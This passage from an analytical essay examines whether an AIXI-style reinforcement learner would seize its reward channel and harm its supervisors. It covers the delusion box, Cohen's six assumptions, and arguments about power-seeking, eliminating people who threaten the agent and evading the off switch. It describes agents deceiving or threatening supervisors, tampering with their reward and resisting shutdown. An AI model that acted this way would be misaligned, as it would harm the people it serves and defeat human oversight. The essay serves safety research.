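# Would a general reinforcement learner harm the humans who reward it? The arguments and their assumptions

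## The agent, its reward and the humans who supply it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it chooses actions to make the total high. It doesn't know in advance how its surroundings work or which actions bring reward. Most practical systems learn a narrow range of tasks. A general reinforcement learner is the theoretical extreme, an agent that could learn any environment whose behaviour a computer program can reproduce. If people supply its reward, it would learn about them too, and researchers disagree about what it would do with that knowledge. Some argue that it would eventually take control of its reward and harm the people who supply it. Others argue that pleasing those people, or doing them good, would be simpler, safer or better rewarded.

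### The loop and the button

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes an agent that interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Leike's example is a robot whose actions move its motors and send data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The agent's history is the record of all its actions, observations and rewards so far.

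Suppose the robot cleans a house and its supervisor holds a button. Each press delivers a reward of 1, and a step without a press delivers 0. The reward channel is the chain of physical things that connects her opinion of the floor to the number in the robot's memory: her eyes, her judgement, her finger, the button, a wire and a memory cell. The robot receives only the channel's output and has to infer the rest.

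Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts the humans on the environment's side of this loop. Both sides send and receive signals, so the set-up is almost symmetrical apart from the reward, which Hutter includes because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The agent has to learn from the humans, who can choose whether to learn from it. The mathematics does not require an account of where the reward comes from, and Leike explicitly sets aside that question, which is the subject of most of the dispute about harm.

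### The AIXI rule

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general reinforcement learner. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind with Hutter among its authors, still treat the theory around it, Universal AI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. For an agent that lives for *m* steps and now stands at step *k*, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule in one line:

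$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program *q* is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given the agent's actions *a*, it prints the observations *o* and rewards *r* that would follow. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce the whole history so far, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The bracket in the middle is the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima on the left average over what the environment might do next and pick the best reply, at each step until the end of the agent's life. The agent then takes the first action of the best plan and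 recalculates at the next step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the same agent, AIXI, more briefly as the optimal policy in a weighted mixture of environments.

As a small example of how the parts work together, suppose the history has ruled out all but two hypotheses about the supervisor. The first is that she presses the button whenever the floor looks clean. The second is that she lifts the rug before she decides. The second takes three more bits to write down, which makes the first eight times as probable, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The robot has ten steps left and there is always more dust. Sweeping a patch of dust under the rug takes one step, and carrying it to the bin takes two.

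If the robot always uses the bin, it gets 5 presses under either hypothesis. If it always uses the rug, it gets 10 under the first hypothesis and none under the second, an average of about 8.9. The robot does better if it first sweeps once under the rug. If a press follows, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the robot keeps using the rug for a total of 10 presses. If no press follows, that rules out the first, and the robot switches to the bin, which yields 4 presses in the remaining nine steps. The average is (8 × 10 + 1 × 4) / 9, or about 9.3. The rule finds this plan because it lets each action depend on what the agent has seen so far.

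The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ make up the universal prior, which represents AIXI's initial beliefs about its environment. Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s to reconcile Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts with Ockham's preference for the simplest. If a universal machine reads coin flips as its program, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. Each extra bit therefore halves a hypothesis's weight, and twenty extra bits cut it to about a millionth. The agent learns only because programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum. Solomonoff proved that predictions made this way converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Leike adds that, for an acting agent, this guarantee covers the consequences of the actions it takes but not of those it never tries.

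### How far ahead the agent looks

The horizon is how many future steps of reward the agent takes into account. Hutter regards it as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A fixed lifetime is the simplest option, but designers seldom know the lifetime in advance. More often they discount, multiplying the weight of each later reward by a constant factor γ a little below 1. Leike measures the effective horizon by counting the steps until only a small share of the total weight remains. With γ = 0.99, 99% of the weight falls within the next 459 steps, and with γ = 0.999, within the next 4,603. For a supervisor who gives reward at most once a minute, the first horizon is about a working day and the second is a little over three days.

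An infinite horizon also causes a problem. Hutter imagines an agent that may take *l* days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ days of unbroken work and that earns reward only on holiday. If its lifetime is known, the agent works for one stretch and then rests until the end. If its lifetime is infinite, another day of work always allows a longer holiday, so the agent keeps working forever and never receives any reward.

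The agent's horizon can affect whether it harms humans, because interfering with the reward channel usually takes preparation. A robot that spends a hundred steps getting at the wire misses the presses it would have earned in that time, and it makes up the loss only if its horizon extends well beyond the hundredth step.

### Why nobody can run it

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs reproduce the history. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general method can distinguish them from slow ones. A machine can run all the programs in parallel and add to a tally whenever one prints the right history. The tally approaches the true value from below, but the machine cannot compute how far away it still is. In 2012 Hutter held that computation could approach AIXI's choices in the limit. Leike proved that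 by default it cannot, because actions may tie, and deciding whether two actions have exactly the same expected reward is harder than approximating either reward. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem.

Hutter's bounded variant, AIXItl, is computable in principle. The letters stand for a limit *t* on computing time per step and a limit *l* on program length. Where AIXI sums over hypotheses about the environment, AIXItl searches through candidate agents:

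1. It generates every string of a fixed length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step it runs every remaining program for at most time *t*. Each puts forward an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. It takes the action that has the highest estimate behind it, reads the new observation and reward, and repeats from the third stage.

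The proofs exclude programs whose estimates are inflated. Hutter shows that, measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits for which a short enough proof exists. Its computing time per step is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a thirteen-letter word, and each program needs only a microsecond, a single action takes some 40 quadrillion years. According to Leike, AIXItl's behaviour does not converge on AIXI's as the limits grow, although Hutter expected it to. Cruder approximations of AIXI run on ordinary computers, and one learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

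### What it means for the agent to model the humans

AIXI's hypotheses are programs for the whole environment, which includes the supervisor. If Hutter is right that the part of the world relevant to humans is mostly computable, some of the programs in the sum contain a working model of her. The agent models the humans only in the sense that, for each course of action open to the robot, some of its surviving hypotheses predict whether she will press the button, whether a tidy-looking rug will fool her, how soon she will tire of checking, and what would make her switch the robot off.

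These predictions enter the rule only through the rewards. A tired supervisor pressing the reward button without looking counts as a run of 1s, and a supervisor reaching for the off switch counts as a run of 0s. Hutter treats a robot's flat battery the same way as the off switch. The supervisor's comfort, health and survival matter only where they change these numbers. Even if the agent predicts with great accuracy that an action will injure her, the injury counts against the action only by the number of presses the agent expects to lose.

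The same knowledge can make the agent docile or exploitative. Hutter argues that AIXI would learn to heed a teacher without being programmed to, because worked examples carry far more information than whether a reward button is pressed, and an agent that attends to them earns reward sooner. He also observes that in a game it would learn to play the safest strategy against a perfect opponent, but would take advantage of an opponent with limited rationality. Human supervisors have limited rationality, which suggests that AIXI would take advantage of them too.

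People's beliefs about the agent can also affect the reward they give it. The supervisor may withhold a press today because of what she thinks the robot is planning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that standard AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. Its environments can contain other agents but not itself. No program in the sum can contain an exact copy of AIXI either, since AIXI is uncomputable. But a program can contain a person's rough idea of what the robot is planning.

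### Pleasing, benefiting, manipulating, seizing

Arguments about such agents often run together four outcomes that differ a good deal for the people involved.

The robot benefits its supervisor if it gets its presses by making her better off, for example by putting the dust in the bin so that the house is cleaner. It pleases her if it gets them by making her approve, whether or not she is better off. The two coincide as long as she approves of what is good for her and can tell whether it has happened. A robot that hides dust under the rug can please her without benefiting her. It can do the same without hiding anything, for example by serving cake at every meal to someone who likes cake and has diabetes.

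Manipulation begins when the robot tries to influence the judge instead of cleaning the floor. It might lie about where the dust went, flatter her, or threaten to break the crockery unless she presses the button, but she is still the one who presses it. The boundary between manipulation and pleasing is not sharp, because a robot that relies on her not looking under the rug differs only slightly from one that makes sure she never looks. If the robot seizes the reward channel, she no longer decides whether it gets the reward. It holds the button down itself, feeds current into the wire, or writes the number directly into the memory cell.

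Manipulating and seizing are both forms of reward intervention, in which the agent changes how its reward is supplied instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In 2007 Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might well manipulate or threaten their human teachers, and that this would be true of any intelligence superior to ours. But he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking its own reward feedback, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because the hack would be unlikely to help it survive. Leike disagrees about hacking. He holds that changing the reward mechanism is the most efficient way to get reward for an agent able to alter its own hardware and software, and that such an agent would afterwards try only to protect its own existence. Changing the reward mechanism in this way is usually called wireheading, a name that goes back to a 1954 experiment by Olds and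 Milner in which rats could stimulate the reward centre of their own brains through an implanted wire.

In many modern systems, the reward channel also includes a reward function that developers train on human feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore lists feedback tampering as well as wireheading. In one of its cases, an agent discovers that it can write the next update to its own reward function and substitutes a version that always returns the maximum reward.

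In this debate, an outcome is catastrophic if it kills people on a large scale or permanently takes away their power to direct their own affairs, including the power to correct the agent or switch it off. Hutter had something close to this in mind in 2012 when he left open whether AIXI would be benign or would "kill or enslave humans". None of the outcomes described above is catastrophic by definition. A robot that tapes its button down and sits in a cupboard has failed at cleaning but hurt nobody. In the theory, by contrast, a catastrophic action is one that deprives the agent of its own future reward, such as a first move after which every reward is zero.

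### The two cases in outline

The case for harm starts with the supervisor, who is only one link in the reward channel, and an unreliable one. She might not press the reward button, whereas a robot that held the button could press it at every step until somebody took it back. An agent that understands the channel and looks far enough ahead would therefore get more reward by controlling it. Once in control, it would gain a little more from each step it took to prevent interference, and people are the most likely to interfere. They also use energy and materials that could go into defending the button. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the conclusion broadly, saying that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. The detailed version of the argument rests on six assumptions.

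The opposing argument starts from the agent's history. By the time the robot could overpower anyone, it has seen thousands of presses follow from satisfying people, and it can continue in the same way without a new hypothesis about its reward or a fight. People also charge it, repair it and teach it. An attempt to take over may fail, and the robot would then probably be switched off and receive a run of zeros. On this view, a long horizon favours peace because the agent has more to lose. A stronger version of the argument is that suitable teaching could lead the agent to do people real good, because its reward would rise as they flourished. Hutter raised this possibility, altruism as an extended form of egoism, when he asked whether pure reward maximisers would turn out to be psychopaths or friends.

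## The argument from controlling the reward to harming the humans

The argument for catastrophe has two steps. First, the agent takes control of its own reward. Then its efforts to keep that control harm people. Each step needs its own argument, because a robot that tapes down its reward button and stays in a cupboard has taken control of its reward without harming anyone.

### What Hutter wrote and what he denied saying

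Hutter's remarks about manipulation and hard drugs date from his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. There he raised direct hacking only for agents that have no human teachers to manipulate or threaten. One example is a robot whose reward is proportional to its battery charge and so serves its survival. The robot could rewire the battery sensor to always read "full", but Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist doing this for the sake of its long-term survival.

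His reason covers fewer cases than it seems to. AIXI maximises the reading on the sensor, and it can predict that a flat battery would end the reading, whether true or false. Its best plan may therefore be to fake the reading and keep charging the battery. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button, the reward never tracked the agent's survival, and the main danger in taking the button is that the person will object.

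Accounts differ on how far Hutter went beyond this passage in conversation. In 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, wrote that Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button, after a discussion with staff of the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded. When an acquaintance asked Hutter about it, he answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky conceded that he might have misremembered, but he also recalled Hutter responding to the concern by proposing a variant of AIXI that discounts the future so steeply that it would just keep pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. A colleague who had seemed to confirm the story turned out to have overheard a different conversation, with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber.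 The argument does not depend on whose account is right, and in 2022 Hutter co-authored work that argues for both steps.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) treats step one more formally. It places an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action in the world, and a program that sets how the box alters the incoming signals. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. A robot with such a box can go on mopping for its presses, or it can program the box to turn every reward into a 1. The box stands for any way an agent could change its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

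Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all plan much as AIXI does but maximise different things.

The reinforcement learner programs the box to put out a constant 1, provided it is confident enough that there is a box. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, and that figure generously supposes that a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than the point at which

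$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

This threshold is two thirds for a robot that earns a press on half its steps, and about 99% for one that earns a press on 99 steps out of 100. Rewarding the robot more often can therefore delay the point at which the proof applies. But as long as mopping earns less than the maximum reward, enough evidence for the box will push the robot past the threshold.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. It gets value only once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps, but faking the right observations with the box takes three. The agent will fake them once it puts the probability that the box will work above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

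The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly, and it does so early, because learning that the box exists takes fewer mistakes than learning how the rest of the world works.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to learn as much as it can by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it learns nothing about the outside world from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

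They support these results with arguments and give proofs only where they could. The model also leaves out conflict. Nothing in the outside world can reach the program in the box, so nobody can take it away, and an agent that uses it has no reason to fight anyone over it.

In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the world read and overwrite the agent's code. In a special case of this model, the agent either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton", a program that repeats one action forever and sets the box to output 0. An intact agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, and a simpleton gets none. Because the agent is rewarded exactly when its code is intact, the best policy for a reinforcement learner is the same as the best policy for an agent whose only task is to preserve its code.

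The second model also bears on Hutter's comparison with hard drugs. A reinforcement learner has to falsify only the reward part of its input, so it can still perceive danger, whereas the prediction-seeking agent must replace all of its input and can't. Ring and Orseau point out that their reinforcement learner, unlike a human drug user, keeps its capacity to reason. It can deceive itself about reward and still look after itself, and Hutter gave no reason to think AIXI would not do both.

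An agent that aims to survive need not be dangerous to anyone. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways the goal-seeking agent might find safety before it uses the box. Their model doesn't determine which of these an agent would choose.

### The six assumptions

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to know about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would find out for itself. People give a reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

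The argument turns on two rival hypotheses. On the distal hypothesis, reward depends on the state of the world that the humans care about, such as a clean floor. On the proximal hypothesis, it depends on the physical event that delivers it, such as the button going down. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, restated the six assumptions in an essay of the same year, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words they are these:

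| | Assumption | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about how its surroundings work at least as well as a human does. | One |
| 2 | When it is uncertain, it probably understands what it would gain and lose by finding out, and acts rationally on that. | One |
| 3 | It probably does not start out with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis and against the proximal one. | One |
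| 4 | It can test the two hypotheses against each other, and the test costs little whichever is true. | One |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough actions open to it can probably manage it. | One and two |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible. | Two |

The cleaning robot illustrates how assumptions 1 to 4 work together. The robot thinks of both hypotheses and sees that it matters which is right, because its best plan for the rest of its life depends on the answer. It has no prejudice strong enough to make a test pointless, and testing is easy because it can lean the mop on the button while the floor is still dirty. If the reward arrives, the distal hypothesis is false, and from then on the robot plans to get the button pressed. Cohen accepts that particular designs can escape some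 of these assumptions, and says that he has constructed an agent for which assumption 2 fails. Assumption 1 also has to mean that the agent deliberately aims at reward and forms hypotheses about where it comes from. Cohen later conceded that his wording does not make this clear, and critics deny that training by reward has to produce such an agent.

A robot that plans to get its reward button pressed may still leave the pressing to its supervisor. *Reward button alignment* suggests that designers might exploit this. It argues that a brain-like AI could come to want people to press its button, much as an addict wants a drug, and that this might serve as one stage in a larger safety plan. Step one also requires that the robot be able to take the button and keep it, so it depends on assumption 5.

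### From keeping the reward to taking the energy

Cohen and Hutter set out step two for general readers in an October 2022 article for The Conversation. Their agent's reward is whatever number its camera sees, and it has discovered that a number on a piece of paper in front of the lens works as well as the display the camera is supposed to read. It then acts to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans could all damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk a little further. It would therefore compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have no energy left to live on if it is possible to gain so much power and if advanced agents beat humans in direct competition.

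A news item from the University of Oxford, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, gives the same argument and adds a more direct one. In its example, an agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling human, and it has glued a photograph of one over the lens. The agent might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. Here people are a threat to the agent's reward, whereas in the argument from energy they compete with it for resources. If people promised never to touch the camera and the agent fully trusted them, they would no longer be a threat, but they would still be using energy and growing food on land that could hold defences.

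In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts suggested that the agent could seal off its surroundings to stop people from interfering. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. He said that if the agent could raise its probability of maximal reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it would choose the actions that did so.

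Even this small improvement matters because the stake is large. Suppose the agent would lose the whole million years of reward if it failed. Cutting the probability of failure by nine in ten million then adds nearly eleven months of expected reward. An agent that does not discount the future would therefore give up ten months of presses to build its comet defence. It may not have to give up any, because the tape can hold the button down while the agent builds.

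With a shorter horizon, the same improvement is worth much less. If the discount factor is 0.999 per step, all the presses an agent could ever receive are together worth 1,000 immediate presses, and the improvement is worth less than a thousandth of a press. Such an agent would not skip even one press to build the comet defence, but it would still build it if it could do so without missing any. The argument for unlimited expansion therefore requires either a very long horizon or an agent whose reward arrives whatever else it is doing.

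People don't go as far as comet-proofing their houses because they are reluctant to use the effort and energy it would take. Cohen says it is unclear how anyone would build that reluctance into an agent. A designer could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but if the penalty reaches the agent through the same channel as the reward, an agent that controls the channel can cancel the penalty.

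In the same interview, the host objected that an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets could more easily hack its own code than take over the world. Cohen replied that a hack alone would never be enough, because an agent that set its reward memory to the maximum today would predict that somebody would shut it down tomorrow. On his account, the agent has to put itself beyond people's reach before its reward can last, so much of the harm in step two may happen while the agent is still completing step one. Cohen adds in his essay that the off switch may not help. Before anyone notices a problem, the agent could have launched other programs that gather power to guard its reward channel, and these would keep running even if the original computer lost electricity.

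### An agent with nothing left to gain

Critics have answered that the reward has a maximum at each step, and an agent with its button held down receives that maximum every time. All plans that keep the button down are then equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer one that includes a war. On this view, AIXI would only press its button until the electricity ran out.

The plans are equally good only if they are equally safe from interruption. For example, a robot might have a million button presses ahead of it and a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will open the cupboard at the start and permanently remove the button. It gets the maximum reward at each step while it has the button, but its expected total is only 999,000 presses, and locking the cupboard could raise that total. The objection does hold for an agent that sees no way to change its chance of interruption, or that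 cannot represent its own destruction. Whether AIXI can represent its own destruction is a separate difficulty with the model.

A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Holding a button down takes very little power. If the mechanism draws one watt, a million years of pressing uses about 8.8 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in under nine hours. An agent with a fixed horizon could set aside that much, with a generous margin, and leave the rest of the world's energy alone. Cohen would say the problem is the margin, because defences can always be stronger. But the first lock helps the agent far more than the millionth, and each further measure is worth taking only if its benefit outweighs the trouble it provokes. The objection is weaker for an agent with no fixed lifetime, since extra fuel allows extra presses even in a universe with no threats.

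Running faster would not earn AIXI more reward if its lifetime is fixed, because that lifetime is a number of steps. So AIXI would not have the motive that some participants in these debates have suggested, which is to use energy to run faster and fit more rewards into the time available. But a faster machine would finish its steps sooner, leaving less time for anything to go wrong, so it could be an alternative to a large fortress.

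### Leaving with the button

If people are a danger to the agent, it might do better to leave. It could build a spaceship, load the reward button, a power supply and as much of its own hardware as it needed, and travel somewhere nobody would bother to follow. It could then press the button without having to defeat anyone. Proponents of this idea think leaving would be simpler and less risky than exterminating humans, who have weapons and know the terrain.

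Defenders of step two have two replies. First, the ship would carry only a small part of the energy that the agent could have had by staying, which matters if the agent needs energy for defence or for a longer life. Second, the humans left behind may be slow and weak by the agent's standards, but they have already built one machine that could outwit them and may well build another. That machine might come looking for resources instead of spending its time pressing a button, and distance would protect the agent much less from it than from humans.

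This second reply seems to me the best reason to think that an agent would interfere with people who meant it no harm.

However, this argument supports a weaker conclusion than extermination. To remove the risk of a rival, the agent would only have to permanently stop people from building advanced computers, which would not require killing anyone. That outcome would still be catastrophic, because people would lose the power to direct their own affairs for good.

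One critic of Cohen's essay made a more basic complaint. He could follow the argument up to the claim that agents would intervene in the provision of their reward, but he did not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. The complaint is fair, because the assumptions do not cover energy, the risks of a fight or the alternatives to one. Assumption 5 makes a takeover possible and assumption 6 makes victory likely, but an agent that maximises expected reward would attempt a takeover only if it expected more reward from that than from leaving people alone.

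### Comparing two small risks

Suppose the agent already controls its reward button and can press it a million more times. If it leaves people alone, there is a 0.001 probability that they will regain control and it will get no presses. If it tries to remove them, there is a probability *q* that it will fail and lose all the presses. Leaving them alone yields 999,000 presses on average, and attacking yields 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*), so attacking is better for the agent only if *q* is below 0.001. On average, the agent gains 900 presses by attacking if *q* is 0.0001 and loses 9,000 if *q* is 0.01.

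This comparison assumes that either kind of defeat costs the agent all million presses, that a successful attack removes every danger, that the attack itself uses up no presses, and that the agent has no third option. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time moves the threshold:

| Change to the comparison | The attack pays only if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| People who regain control do so, on average, halfway through the million presses | 0.0005 |
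| After a successful attack, a chance of 0.0004 of losing everything remains | about 0.0006 |
| The agent can leave with the button at a total risk of 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

All three changes favour peace, but others favour attack. If people are likely to build a rival machine, the agent's chance of losing control to them may be far above 0.001, and the threshold rises with that chance. The agent can also wait and prepare until *q* has fallen, as long as the danger from people does not grow faster in the meantime.

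Under Assumption 6, the agent is only "likely" to win, so the assumption does not settle the comparison. An agent with a 95% chance of victory would lose 49,000 presses on average by attacking when it could have sat still. A defender can answer that a sufficiently advanced agent is one whose chance of failure is as small as the argument requires. But if people cannot defeat such an agent when it attacks, they will also struggle to take its button away when it does not. Greater ability reduces both the risk of attacking and the risk of sitting still, so the argument for harm needs a reason why the first should shrink faster. One such reason is that people could build a rival machine only if the agent left them free to do so.

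However, Cohen says in his interview that an agent almost certain of maximal reward forever would become wary of doing anything that had never been done before, such as breaking open its own computer, in case something went wrong. He describes the agent as reaching that certainty only after it has secured its position, but an agent that was nearly as certain beforehand would have the same reason to be wary of a war.

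### Cohen's estimate of the risk

Cohen wrote his 2022 essay for a prize competition held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund had asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if people deployed artificial general intelligence by 2070. Cohen put the probability above 35%. He set no deadline for the catastrophe and excluded systems of merely human ability. He thought the danger came from agents capable of taking over the world.

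He reached the figure by adding up ways to survive. He chose each probability to be optimistic and added them as though no two could occur together, which makes the total as high as possible:

| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce laws that prevent dangerous agents | 20% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using an advanced AI that breaks one of the six assumptions | 13% |
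| Fewer than ten careless developers ever run such an agent, even where it is legal | 3% |
| Careless developers run such agents, but every agent happens to break an assumption | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. The figure for laws starts from a 30% chance that every wealthy country where developers would want to live bans such agents, and falls to 20% because the bans must also be enforced successfully. Cohen was more hopeful about individual assumptions than the last 10% suggests. For instance, he gave a 40% chance that assumption 2 would fail for at least two fifths of the agents that careless developers run. But he argues that a single agent satisfying all six assumptions is enough to kill everyone, so an assumption that fails for only some agents would not prevent catastrophe.

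These are the judgements of one researcher, Cohen, who warned readers not to mistake the optimistic figures for his real estimates. He also thought that other dangers from AI might have to be added to the total. The larger weakness is that he treats catastrophe as certain once an agent meets the six assumptions. If there is an even chance that step two, the argument from control to harm, is mistaken, 39% becomes about 20%. That discount applies only if the argument holds for every such agent or for none. If it held for some agents and not for others, the risk would rise with the number of agents. With ten agents, each independently having an even chance of being harmless, the chance that all ten are harmless is about one in a thousand.

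## What the agent could conclude its reward depends on

A robot that was certain only a clean floor could get its reward button pressed would see no point in pressing the button with its mop. An agent has a reason to take control of its reward only if it concludes that doing so would bring it more reward. That conclusion depends on whether it adopts the distal hypothesis, that reward depends on the clean floor, or the proximal hypothesis, that reward depends on the button.

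### The box and the camera

In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter use an imaginary box to explain the difficulty. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. This is a generous assumption, because the box is always right, while human supervisors misjudge things, get tired and fall for tricks. Any trouble that remains therefore cannot come from bad judgement about what is good.

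Every reward the agent has received matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's image. Future rewards will match the number on the box under the distal hypothesis, and the number in the image under the proximal hypothesis. Cohen told Hear This Idea that these belong to a larger family of hypotheses, including one in which reward equals the number sent down the wire after the program has read the image. He took the names from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about what makes a thought refer to an object rather than to the sensations the object causes.

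More experience of the same sort doesn't help the agent choose. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the hypotheses after any history:

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{history})}{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{history})}=\frac{P(\text{history}\mid\text{proximal})}{P(\text{history}\mid\text{distal})}\times\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses give the history the same probability. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the odds are the same after ten million rewards as they were before the first.

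The hypotheses make different predictions only when the number on the box differs from the number the camera records. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and somebody holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward physically comes from the camera, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No reward could refute the proximal hypothesis this way, since every reward reaches the agent through the channel. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an inability to separate a message from its referent, the thing the message is about. Cohen grants that both hypotheses are equally correct for an agent that never interferes with the channel.

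Cohen says that an agent's program turns observations and rewards into actions, and that he has seen no convincing account of where a sentence telling the agent to make the world better would enter such a program and have the intended effect. He doesn't claim that such an account is impossible. Chatbots now routinely follow written instructions, but developers teach them to do so partly by rewarding them, and the same ambiguity applies to those rewards.

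An agent convinced that its reward depends on the box would do its best to improve the world, although Cohen thinks it might still seek power to make sure things went well. If its reward instead came from a person reporting her own satisfaction, an agent that believed the distal hypothesis would have a reason not to take over, because a takeover might leave her dissatisfied.

### Whether the agent would try to find out

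Assumption 2 is that the agent rationally weighs whether finding out is worthwhile. Cohen says the agent shouldn't bother with a test if one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other and the agent cares about only its next five rewards. It should run the test if the two hypotheses are comparably plausible, the test requires little sacrifice and the agent has a long time to act. AIXI's rule makes this calculation automatically, which is why the cleaning robot in the earlier example swept one patch of dust under the rug to see how its supervisor would react.

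Cohen argues that agents people might actually build would also have to behave this way to be competent. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what produces points. One of his interviewers brought up a game in which the prize is a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen during training. An agent might learn to fetch the star or to go right. Cohen answered that if the star later appears on the left, a competent agent tries whichever idea seems more plausible, watches the reward and adjusts. An agent that had already settled on going right would fail. Dismissing hypotheses that experience has not ruled out therefore hurts performance, and Cohen expects better learning algorithms to do it less.

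In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he gives a 10% chance that the assumption fails for at least four fifths of the very advanced agents that careless developers run, and a 5% chance that it fails for at least nine tenths. It fails, for example, for his own pessimistic agent, which avoids unfamiliar courses of action.

An agent can also carry out the test without reasoning about it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ran simple learners in a small grid of tiles. Some tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile had a true reward of 0, but an agent standing on it observed a reward of 1. One learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action leads to, and took a random action a tenth of the time. It found the corrupt tile by accident and spent almost all its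 time there because the observed reward was higher. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, it averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.0092 in true reward. Random actions can find a fault in the channel when it is only a few moves away. In a house or a city, they would hardly ever result in attaching a sheet of paper in front of a camera, so an agent would need some reason to try it.

### Whether the prior rules out the channel

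A rational agent still won't test a hypothesis that it gives almost no weight. Assumption 3 requires only that the agent give the proximal hypothesis enough weight to be worth investigating, even if it favours another.

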